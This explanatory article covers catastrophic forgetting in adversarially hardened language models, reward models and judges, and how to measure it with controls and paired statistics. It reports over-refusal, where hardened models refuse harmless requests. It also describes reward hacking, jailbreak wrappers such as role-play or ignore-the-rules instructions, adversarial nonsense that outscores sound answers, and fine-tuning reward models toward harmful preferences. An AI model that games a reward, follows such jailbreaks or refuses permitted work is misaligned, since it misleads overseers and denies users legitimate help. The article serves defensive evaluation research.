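# Catastrophic forgetting in adversarially trained models: does hardening against one attack erode general capability?

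## What a model can forget when it is trained against an attack

Adversarial training is used to make a machine-learning model resistant to an attack by training it on examples of that attack, paired with the correct answers. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the 2010s that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture. Developers now apply the same method to language models, where the attack is usually text, such as a disguised harmful request.

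A neural network uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) for everything it does, so training that changes its response to an attack may change other responses too. Researchers have known since at least 1989 that networks trained on one task after another tend to lose ability on the earlier one. They call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Whether it happens to models hardened against attack matters most for reward models and judges, because developers train another language model, the policy, to earn high scores from them. A reward model learns from human choices between responses and gives each response a score, while a judge is a language model that assesses other models' responses. A defect in the scoring affects what the policy learns and may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score through a flaw in the reward model without giving a better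 response.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to an input. The worst loss that the attacker can cause on a single example is

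$$W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

and adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average of this quantity smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W_\theta(x,y).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss largest while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on these worst cases across the data. In practice, training alternates between the two by attacking the current model on a small batch of inputs, taking one ordinary training step on the altered inputs with their original labels, and then attacking the updated model.

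For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually lets each pixel value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and considerably stronger because it takes several smaller steps, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it.

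For text, which has no pixels to change, $\mathcal{S}$ becomes something like the set of rewordings that leave a request's meaning unchanged. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests from a public test set as training data. Each is paired with a jailbreak, which is the same request wrapped in role-play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction to ignore the rules. The model learns to answer the wrapped version with the refusal it already gives to the plain one. A fixed list of known jailbreaks replaces the inner maximum. This is adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training applied to a model that has already learned something else.

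### How a reward model learns, and what an attack does to its loss

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model that already follows instructions, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The usual recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the chosen response has score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the chosen response at $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss for the pair, in the form that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

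$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. Adding ten to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, since both depend only on the difference.

Suppose an attacker has found a piece of fluent nonsense that scores 3.0 where a sound answer scores 1.0. Training on this pair, with the sound answer marked as chosen, starts from a difference of −2, a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which is 0.88 for the adversarial pair and 0.27 for the ordinary pair above. Other things equal, the adversarial pair moves the weights about three times as far. Larger updates are useful for correcting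 mistakes, but they also mean that a few adversarial pairs can dominate a batch of ordinary pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the batch contains no ordinary pairs, the loss does not measure any damage to how the model ranks them.

### Catastrophic forgetting, and four losses that go by that name

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of an earlier ability caused by later training on something else. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) demonstrated it in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* with twenty tasks, each made by rotating a set of handwritten digits through a different fixed angle. A small network trained on all twenty tasks mixed together, with five passes through the data, reached an average accuracy of 89%. A network of the same design trained on the tasks one at a time, with five passes over each, ended at 43%. With only one pass over each task, the sequential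 network ended at 53%, so the extra passes lowered its accuracy. The gap between mixed and sequential training cannot be explained by the network being too small, because the same design learned all twenty tasks when they were mixed.

In work on hardened models, "forgetting" often refers to four different losses, each of which can occur without the others.

The most familiar loss is in clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked inputs in the task the model was built for. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack. An image classifier has lost clean accuracy if it withstands altered photographs but mislabels more unaltered ones than it did before.

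General capability is broader and covers performance on tasks unrelated to the attack. It matters for language models because they are used for so many of them. A chat model that resists jailbreaks after training but solves fewer arithmetic problems has lost some general capability. Researchers call the same loss the alignment tax when the later training targets human preferences in general rather than an attack.

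A model may also lose resistance to earlier attacks. For example, if developers harden it against one jailbreak and then another, the first may start to work again. Tests of knowledge and reasoning would miss this loss because they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

Reward models and judges can also lose preference understanding, the ability to pick the better response across many kinds of request. A reward model might learn to mark down the nonsense that once fooled it but become worse at telling a good poem from a bad one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that training on 1,000 pairs from one subject can change a reward model's judgement elsewhere. Reward models fine-tuned to prefer harmful answers in 1,000 medical or financial pairs also came to prefer harmful answers to open-ended general questions. A control model trained for the same number of steps on 1,000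 medical pairs, in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen, developed no such general preference. The same harmful pairs shifted ordinary language models built on the same foundations far less than they shifted the reward models. This training was not a defence against an attack, and the control suggests that the content of the pairs matters more than their narrowness.

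### Fine-tuning against joint retraining

Whether a lost capability counts as forgetting depends on how the model was trained. Adversarial fine-tuning continues training the old model on adversarial examples, while joint retraining trains a new model from scratch on the original data and the adversarial examples together. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses joint retraining. Its attack searches for responses that the reward model scores above a normal response, even though a measure of uncertainty marks them as unlike the training data and probably poor. The defence adds about 1,000 pairs of adversarial and normal responses to the original preference data, with the normal response marked as preferred. It then trains a new reward model and attacks that one. The experiment on harmful preferences used the same number of pairs, but here they are mixed with the rest of the reward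 model's training data.

The loss on the original data is $L_o$, and the loss on the adversarial examples is $L_a$. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples alone starts from weights where $L_o$ is low, but it minimises only $L_a$, so $L_o$ can rise. Joint retraining minimises $L_o + L_a$, so the total improves despite a rise in $L_o$ only if $L_a$ falls by more.

Joint retraining cannot cause forgetting in the strict sense, because a fresh model has no earlier ability to lose. It can still produce a worse model than training on the original data alone. If the old weights minimise $L_o$, the joint solution can at best match them on the original data. It may do better on new data, since extra examples sometimes help a model generalise. The joint loss does not include tasks that appear in neither dataset, so joint retraining does not directly protect general capability.

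Adversarial training can substantially lower accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.3%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%. The adversarially trained network was trained under attack from the start and never had the higher accuracy to forget, so the eight-point gap is a trade-off. On handwritten digits, a far easier task, clean accuracy was 99.2% with ordinary training and 98.8% with adversarial training. Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD gave every input the same label, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers.

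A "fresh" reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, so only its preference training starts from scratch. During that training, the underlying language model can forget some of what it learned in pretraining. A reward model trained on the original data alone can forget in the same way, so comparing the two removes most of the effect.

Replay falls between the two methods. It starts from the old weights but mixes some earlier training examples into the later training, which keeps part of $L_o$ in the objective. A drop in capability was probably forgetting if replay or joint retraining removes it, but it needs another explanation if it remains after joint retraining.

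### Catastrophic overfitting and over-refusal

Catastrophic overfitting and catastrophic forgetting have similar names and both happen suddenly, but they have different causes. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting by how accuracy changes when a model is trained with a weak attack, such as FGSM, and tested with a stronger one, such as PGD. At some point during training, accuracy under the weak attack jumps and accuracy under the strong attack collapses, on both training and test data. In the paper's example, this happens around the thirteenth pass through the data.

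Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), who named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, show that clean accuracy may not reveal it. A CIFAR-10 classifier they trained with plain FGSM had a clean accuracy of 85.18% but a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. When they started each FGSM step from a random point inside the permitted set, clean accuracy was nearly the same (85.32%), but robust accuracy was 44.01%. They think the failure occurs because plain FGSM moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network becomes robust only at those values and not in between. Consistent with this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that small FGSM changes fooled the collapsed model more effectively than large ones, though they regard the underlying cause as unsettled.

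The collapsed model has lost robustness that it had a few passes earlier, but it was not trained on anything else in between. The data and the attack stayed the same, and the model got better at exactly what the training measured. Replaying old examples, a remedy for forgetting, would therefore not address the problem. Wong and colleagues could catch the collapse by running a short PGD attack on one small batch after each pass and stopping training when accuracy fell.

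Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is specific to language models. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often trigger it. The model may still know how to answer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) measured refusals and capability separately for a defence that steers a model while it runs. At the default strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hardly changed, although some versions of the defence did worse at coding and using software tools. Because this defence works at run time, the added refusals cannot come from later training overwriting an earlier skill.

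Lost knowledge is harder to distinguish from refusal in ordinary benchmark results. If a hardened model refuses a chemistry question, the benchmark counts the refusal as a wrong answer, so the score drops even if the model still knows the chemistry. Reading a sample of the failed answers is an easy way to check whether the model refused or got the question wrong.

### Measuring the loss

For general capability the common measure is the drop in mean benchmark score. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write it as follows for $K$ benchmarks, where $c_k(\pi)$ is the score of model $\pi$ on benchmark $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

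$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi), \qquad F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_{\theta}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, before this training, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it. A positive $F$ means the model lost capability on average. If scores on three benchmarks go from 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.66, 0.61 and 0.74, the mean falls from 0.70 to 0.67 and $F$ is 0.03. The formula also works for a reward model if each $c_k$ is the share of response pairs, for one kind of request, in which the model scores the better response higher.

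A value of $F$ means little without an estimate of its error. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which trains a language model on new facts and then on preferences, reports that the mean of six benchmarks changed by −0.071, with a measurement error of ±0.5. The experiment therefore detected no loss, but it does not prove that such training is harmless in itself, because half of the preference data was replay and the experiment did not isolate the effect of replay.

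A deeper weakness of averages is that gains on some questions cancel losses on others, even though learning one fact does not make up for losing another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks each question separately and counts the answers that go from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 12 answers have gone from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The mean has not changed, but raw forgetting is 12%. Some of those losses are lucky guesses that later failed. The paper's proposed correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know the answer. If 30% of answers were wrong before training, this implies that another 10% were right by luck. Multiplying that 10% by the 30% error rate after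 training gives 3% lost by chance, which leaves 9% as forgetting.

Even the corrected figure may overstate how much the model has forgotten. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that, when asked who was president, gave a reply followed by computer code, with the answer sometimes buried in it. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The models still had at least some of the knowledge but had become less likely to follow instructions.

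For a series of attacks the natural measure is backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced it for accuracy. The designers of COPA, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, apply it to defence success, which is one minus the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants). Let $m_{i,j}$ be defence success on attack $j$ after the model has trained on attacks 1 to $i$. For $T$ attacks,

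$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(m_{T,j} - m_{j,j}\right).$$

Take an invented sequence of three attacks:

| | Defence success just after learning it | Defence success after attack 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Attack 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

Backward transfer is (−0.30 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.19. Attack 3 is left out because no training followed it. This is about as bad as the −0.198 that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured for a network with no protection against forgetting, trained on twenty versions of the digit task with scrambled pixels. They reserve the term catastrophic forgetting for large negative values but set no threshold. The average understates the loss on attack 1, which now succeeds in 40% of attempts, up from 10%.

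Papers differ in the sign they give these scores and the baseline they measure from. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the subtraction, so the example would score +0.19 and a lower score would be better. It also reports average forgetting, which measures the drop from the best score the model ever had on each task. If defence success on attack 1 had risen to 0.94 while the model was learning attack 2, average forgetting would be (0.34 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.21, and backward transfer would stay at −0.19. Harmon and colleagues use "backward transfer" only for gains.

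Backward transfer also does not measure how good the defence was to begin with. In the rotated-digit experiment, separate small networks, one per task, had a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 67%, compared with 89% for the network that saw all the tasks mixed. Likewise, a model that never learned to resist attack 1 has no resistance to lose when it trains on attack 2, so its perfect retention score is uninformative unless the defence success rates are reported with it.

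## How out-of-distribution transfer tests detect forgetting

The choice of test data largely determines which losses a measure of forgetting can detect. If developers harden a reward model against fluent nonsense, testing it on more fluent nonsense shows whether the defence works, and testing it on held-out pairs from its original training data shows whether it still fits that data. Neither test covers kinds of requests that were absent from both datasets, such as a poem or a legal question. An out-of-distribution transfer test compares the model's scores before and after hardening, using test data from sources that the hardening did not use.

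### Running the test

The test needs three versions of the model: the original $M_0$, the hardened model $M_H$ and a control $M_C$. The control starts from the same weights as the hardened model and gets the same amount of training, but on harmless data. For a reward model the steps are:

1. Collect response pairs from sources that the defence did not draw on, covering many kinds of request, and remove prompts that also occur in the training data.
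2. Decide how large a loss would matter, for example one percentage point of accuracy.
3. Score every pair with $M_0$ and record whether it ranks the better response higher.
4. Harden one copy of $M_0$, and train another on harmless pairs with the same settings and number of steps.
5. Score the same pairs with both new models, and measure the attack success rate against all three.

If $A(M)$ is accuracy on the outside pairs, the change after hardening splits into two parts:

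$$A(M_H)-A(M_0) = \big[A(M_C)-A(M_0)\big] + \big[A(M_H)-A(M_C)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of further training itself, and the second is the effect of the adversarial examples. Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and ends at 88% in the control and 85% in the hardened model. Any narrow training of that length would probably have caused two of the five points of loss. All five points matter to the developer, but the split indicates whether to change the amount of training or the examples.

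The harmless pairs should resemble the adversarial ones in subject, length and format, and should leave the model something to learn. If $M_0$ already ranks them correctly by a wide margin, their loss is near zero and the control barely trains. Damage that any real training would have caused then looks specific to the adversarial examples. Joint retraining starts from fresh weights, so the comparison there is between two new models, one trained on the original data plus adversarial pairs and the other on the original data plus as many harmless pairs.

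*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same model. Because the model hasn't changed, any difference between the sets is noise. The test matters more for judges than for reward models, because a judge that writes out its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same pair of answers, whereas a reward model gives an answer essentially the same score every time.

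### Reading the results

| Attack success rate | Hardened model on outside data | Control on outside data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The defence works and the test found no loss |
| Falls | Worse | Unchanged | The adversarial examples caused the loss |
| Falls | Worse | Equally worse | Further narrow training caused the loss, whatever its content |
| Falls | Better | Unchanged | The adversarial examples taught something that transfers |
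| Unchanged | Any | Any | The defence failed, so the result says little about the cost of a working one |

Testing on held-out data from the original source as well as outside data helps narrow down the cause of a loss. If accuracy drops on outside data but not on the original source, the model has probably come to rely on features specific to its training data. A drop on the original source alone suggests that the adversarial labels contradict the original ones. Neither pattern shows whether the loss is forgetting or an unavoidable trade-off, and telling them apart requires replay or joint retraining.

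The table also applies to each kind of request separately, and an overall score can hide changes in individual parts. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested fine-tuned models on seven aspects of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but two aspects, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly. Because he had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them before the main experiment.

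### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Hardening a model and then retesting it on old data has a precedent in work on challenge datasets, whose test examples are altered so that models fail on them but people do not. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) investigated whether these failures come from the model or its training data. They fine-tuned models on a small number of challenge examples, tested them on both the challenge set and the original test set, and distinguished three outcomes.

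In outcome 1, the model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original performance. Several of the experiments used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the empty phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence misled the models. After training on 100 challenge examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, one model closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. The models could handle such sentences but had not been trained on them.

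In outcome 2, neither score changes much, which points to a weakness in the model itself. Spelling errors gave this result, even for a version of the model that could read individual characters.

Outcome 3 is a drop in performance on the original test set, whatever happens on the challenge set. On a challenge set about numbers, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its original accuracy fell substantially. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, since a baseline with three crude rules scored above 80%. Such rules worked because about 35% of the challenge examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". A reading comprehension challenge set, which added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, gave a similar result. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of one model's gap but lowered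 its original performance by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the fixed position of the misleading sentence.

Outcome 3, now called forgetting after adversarial fine-tuning, also appears in the later paper *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which describes a model that checks statements against tables. Fine-tuning the model on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its accuracy on other counterfactuals but reduced its accuracy on the original test sets.

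Liu and colleagues also warn that if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, a model can succeed by always giving that label, and outcome 3 follows trivially. A reward model could take a similar shortcut if the adversarial response were the longer one in every pair, because it could succeed just by penalizing longer responses.

Inoculation tests for forgetting only on the original test set, and it stops training when performance on the original development data stops improving, so outcome 1 gives no evidence of how the model performs on data from other sources. It also has no control model trained on ordinary examples.

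### Why held-out data from the same source is not enough

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much a same-source test can miss. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The experiments used six preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small reward model on half of the training pairs, had it label the other half, and trained a reward model of about 8 billion weights on those labels. They then tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset (in-distribution data) and on the other two datasets in its category.

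One of the larger models was trained on Anthropic Harmless, a set of comparisons between more and less harmful replies. It beat its small teacher by 3.09 percentage points on held-out pairs from that dataset. The advantage was 1.97 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset, and zero on a third, RAIL. A developer who tested only on the held-out pairs would have reported a clear improvement.

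The study also compared these models with large reward models trained directly on the test dataset's own labels. The plain weak-to-strong models fell short by an average of 1.01 points in-distribution and 6.37 points on outside data. It would be easy to blame the teacher's mistakes for the larger figure, but most of it has another cause. Let $R_T$ be the large model trained on the labels of the test dataset $T$, $R_S$ the large model trained on the labels of the source dataset $S$, and $W_S$ the one trained on the teacher's labels for $S$. With $A_T$ for accuracy on $T$, the gap is

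$$A_T(R_T)-A_T(W_S)=\underbrace{A_T(R_T)-A_T(R_S)}_{5.22}+\underbrace{A_T(R_S)-A_T(W_S)}_{1.15}.$$

So 5.22 of the 6.37 points remain without the teacher's labels. For instance, a large model trained on the labels of HelpSteer3 reached 79.3% on that dataset but only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, where a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached 72.6%. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the two datasets' annotators worked under different instructions.

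A low score on outside data is not evidence of forgetting, and neither is a large gap between same-source and outside scores, because both can exist before hardening. The relevant baseline is the same model's earlier score on the same outside pairs, so the test scores $M_0$ first. Le and colleagues compare a large model with a small one, rather than one model before and after training, so their figures do not measure forgetting directly. A penalty on drift from the pretrained model reduced the average outside gap to 5.45 points.

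An earlier experiment in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is useful for choosing the outside data. It compared ordinary reward models with the scores implicit in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a response's score can be computed from how much more probable training has made it. The two kinds were about equal on held-out pairs from the training source, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of comparisons, but on outside data the ordinary reward model was ahead in 95%.

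Lin and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of distribution shift. In a prompt shift, the requests change, as when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the requests stay the same but a different model writes the responses. A hardened reward model will be exposed to both. Response shift is unavoidable in use because the policy's responses change as it learns from the reward model's scores. Testing the two shifts separately helps show whether a loss of accuracy comes from new requests or new responses.

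### What a control adds

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* used the original reward model, built on Llama 3.1, as a control in its experiment on harmful preferences. That model did not prefer the harmful answer in any of 799 test pairs, which covered eight kinds of advice from careers to computer security. Fine-tuning on the harmful medical pairs raised the share of test pairs in which the model preferred the harmful answer to 87.6%, and fine-tuning on the financial pairs raised it to 97.6%, although another table in the paper gives 95.5%. On the seven subjects that each model had not trained on, the figures were 86.0% and 97.3%, respectively.

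The control model, trained on politeness pairs, tests whether any 1,000 narrow pairs would disturb a reward model as much as the medical pairs did. It scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, compared with 87.6% for the medical model, so about 78 points of the medical model's rate are due to the content of its training pairs. Politeness was a reasonable choice for the control because the original model had no strong preference on those pairs (it scored the politer answer higher in 40% of cases), so it could learn something from them.

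The control pairs were not entirely harmless. Their politer answers tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test pairs tended to be more reassuring, so the control may have learned a slight preference for harmful answers from its own data. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, the control's figure rose to about 19.4%. If the control data contributed to the harm, subtracting the control's result understates the effect of the harmful pairs.

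The size of the change also depended heavily on the outside data. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do about boredom or how to make money quickly, the medical model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs and the financial model in 36.9%, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for the control. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, the overall score fell only from 83.8% to 78.5% for the medical model and 79.0% for the financial model. Even the benchmark's safety score fell by only 11.0 and 6.6 points, respectively. One possible reason for the difference is that the training pairs and the advice pairs came from the same prompt-writing procedure and contain the same sort of plausible bad advice. If so, the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

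The experiment used deliberately harmful training pairs, so it is only weak evidence that a sensible defence, which supplies correct answers, would have effects so far beyond the subject it trains on.

### What averages hide

Like benchmark averages, averages over preference pairs can hide offsetting gains and losses. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, testing it on both after each stage. Their main measure, the margin, is how much training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Their accuracy figure is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the untrained model scores 50% by definition.

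When training on harmlessness came first and training on helpfulness second, the mean margin for harmlessness fell from 0.925 to 0.707 during the second stage, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. The model moved towards the harmless response in 47.5% of 1,000 test pairs, although the averages alone suggest a mild, general erosion. This percentage uses a somewhat different margin, based on the average log-probability per token, so it does not exactly break down the fall from 0.925. In the opposite order, helpfulness declined more. Its mean margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228, only 39.3% of pairs improved, and the largest losses were among the pairs on which the model had been most confident.

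The mean margin can even rise while accuracy falls. On PKU-SafeRLHF, later training on harmlessness raised the mean margin for helpfulness from 0.622 to 1.230, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. In a toy case, four pairs with margins of 1, 1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. If the first margin rises to 5 and the third falls to −1, the mean doubles to 1 because the gain is larger than the loss, but accuracy drops to 50%.

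The second stage of training did not always do harm. With UltraFeedback data, training for honesty after training for instruction-following raised instruction-following accuracy from 85.1% to 87.8%. In every experiment, the later training pushed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to that of the earlier objective, not opposite to it. This measurement covered only the small set of added weights that were trained, but it suggests that a model can forget an earlier objective even when the later one does not directly conflict with it. The study had no control trained on unrelated harmless data, so its results don't separate the effect of the second objective from the effect of more training. It also tested policies, not reward models.

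### How small a loss the test can detect

Recording the result for each pair also makes the test more sensitive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 3,000 pairs at 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points. If we have only one accuracy figure for each model, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_0^2+SE_H^2}$, or about 0.77 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.5 points, so a fall from 90% to 89% would be within the margin of error.

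A paired comparison uses the change on each pair instead. Score a pair $+1$ if only the hardened model ranks it correctly, $-1$ if only the original does, and 0 if the two models agree. With $g$ pairs gained and $l$ pairs lost, the standard error of the mean change is very nearly

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n}-\left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Suppose the hardened model loses 90 pairs and gains 60. The drop is again 30 pairs out of 3,000, or one point, but the standard error is now 0.41 points and the margin 0.8. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.8 to −0.2 points and excludes zero, so the paired test detects the loss. The paired test is more precise because both models were tested on the same pairs, and the result was unchanged on 2,850 of them. An unpaired comparison treats the scores as coming from separate random samples, one of which might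 be harder, so it includes a source of noise that cancels here.

Losses limited to one kind of request are much harder to detect because each subset is small. The table applies the same rates of loss and gain to a subset of 400 pairs.

| | 3,000 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs lost and gained | 90 and 60 | 12 and 8 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| Unpaired 95% margin | ±1.5 points | ±4.2 points |
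| Paired 95% margin | ±0.8 points | ±2.2 points |

On 400 pairs, neither method detects the drop. If hardening lowers the score by one point and changes 5% of the results, the paired test on 3,000 pairs will detect the loss in only about 70% of experiments. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly 3,900 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the effects that researchers claim. Testing many subsets, on the other hand, raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent subsets and no real change in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 95% level is 40%.

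These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt are not. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The open-ended questions in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* are a more extreme case, with 800 pairs but only eight questions. The medical model's preference for harmful answers ranged from 69% on one question to zero on two others. Its 16.9% average has a standard error of 1.3 points if the pairs are treated as independent, and about 8 points with Miller's correction. The corrected figure is rough because the formula assumes many clusters, but it shows that eight questions are too few for a precise estimate across open-ended questions in general.

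A judge's verdicts on the same pair can vary, but developers can average out this noise by collecting repeated verdicts. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that such averaging cuts the paired standard error on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

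A result of "no significant change" also needs a margin before it counts as a pass. If the hardened model loses 62 of 3,000 pairs and gains 60, the measured drop is under 0.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval includes losses of up to about 0.8 points. The model passes if the developer decided beforehand that one point was the largest tolerable loss. With the same rates on a 400-pair subset, the interval would include losses of up to about 2 points, so the test would be inconclusive. Kaplan reports such bounds whenever he detects no change.

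### What a pass leaves open

Even a large, well-controlled test may use pairs that are not truly outside the training data. If some test prompts occur in the original preference data, the score before hardening partly reflects memorization. After hardening, the model might still judge the memorized pairs correctly but get worse at judging new ones, and the test would not detect the decline. Overlap with the hardening data, or with old examples replayed during hardening, also makes the test too easy to pass. Developers can search for shared prompts. Bhandari and colleagues compared their helpfulness and harmlessness data this way and found an overlap of 0.86%, but they looked for exact matches, and that kind of search misses paraphrases and translations.

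Saturated benchmarks have a different weakness. When a model already ranks nearly every pair correctly, most pairs are easy for it, so it can become considerably worse at close calls before its accuracy changes much. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the two responses' scores. In the politeness control, the mean gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers shrank from 37.1 to 3.0, though accuracy on those pairs was still 90.5%. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not have changed the rankings, but the spread of the gaps shrank less than their mean, from 13.3 to 2.3. The mean fell from 2.8 times the spread to 1.3 times, which put many more pairs close to a reversal. Reporting this ratio alongside accuracy would give an earlier warning.

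A test set may also share the style of the defence's training data. The reading-comprehension model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned would do well on any new passages whose misleading sentence came last, and *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) likewise suggests that inoculated models may overfit to quirks of the challenge set. If the same language model writes the training pairs for a defence and the pairs for the outside test, a hardened reward model can pass by recognising that model's writing style. Using a second model to write the test pairs partly solves this problem. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* used a second model, but the two sets still shared a method of constructing prompts.

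If a judge can reason before answering, its test results may depend on whether reasoning is switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning off, it became steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Kaplan tested chat models, and judges may behave differently. Still, a developer who tests a judge with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money has not tested the judge in the setting where it is used.

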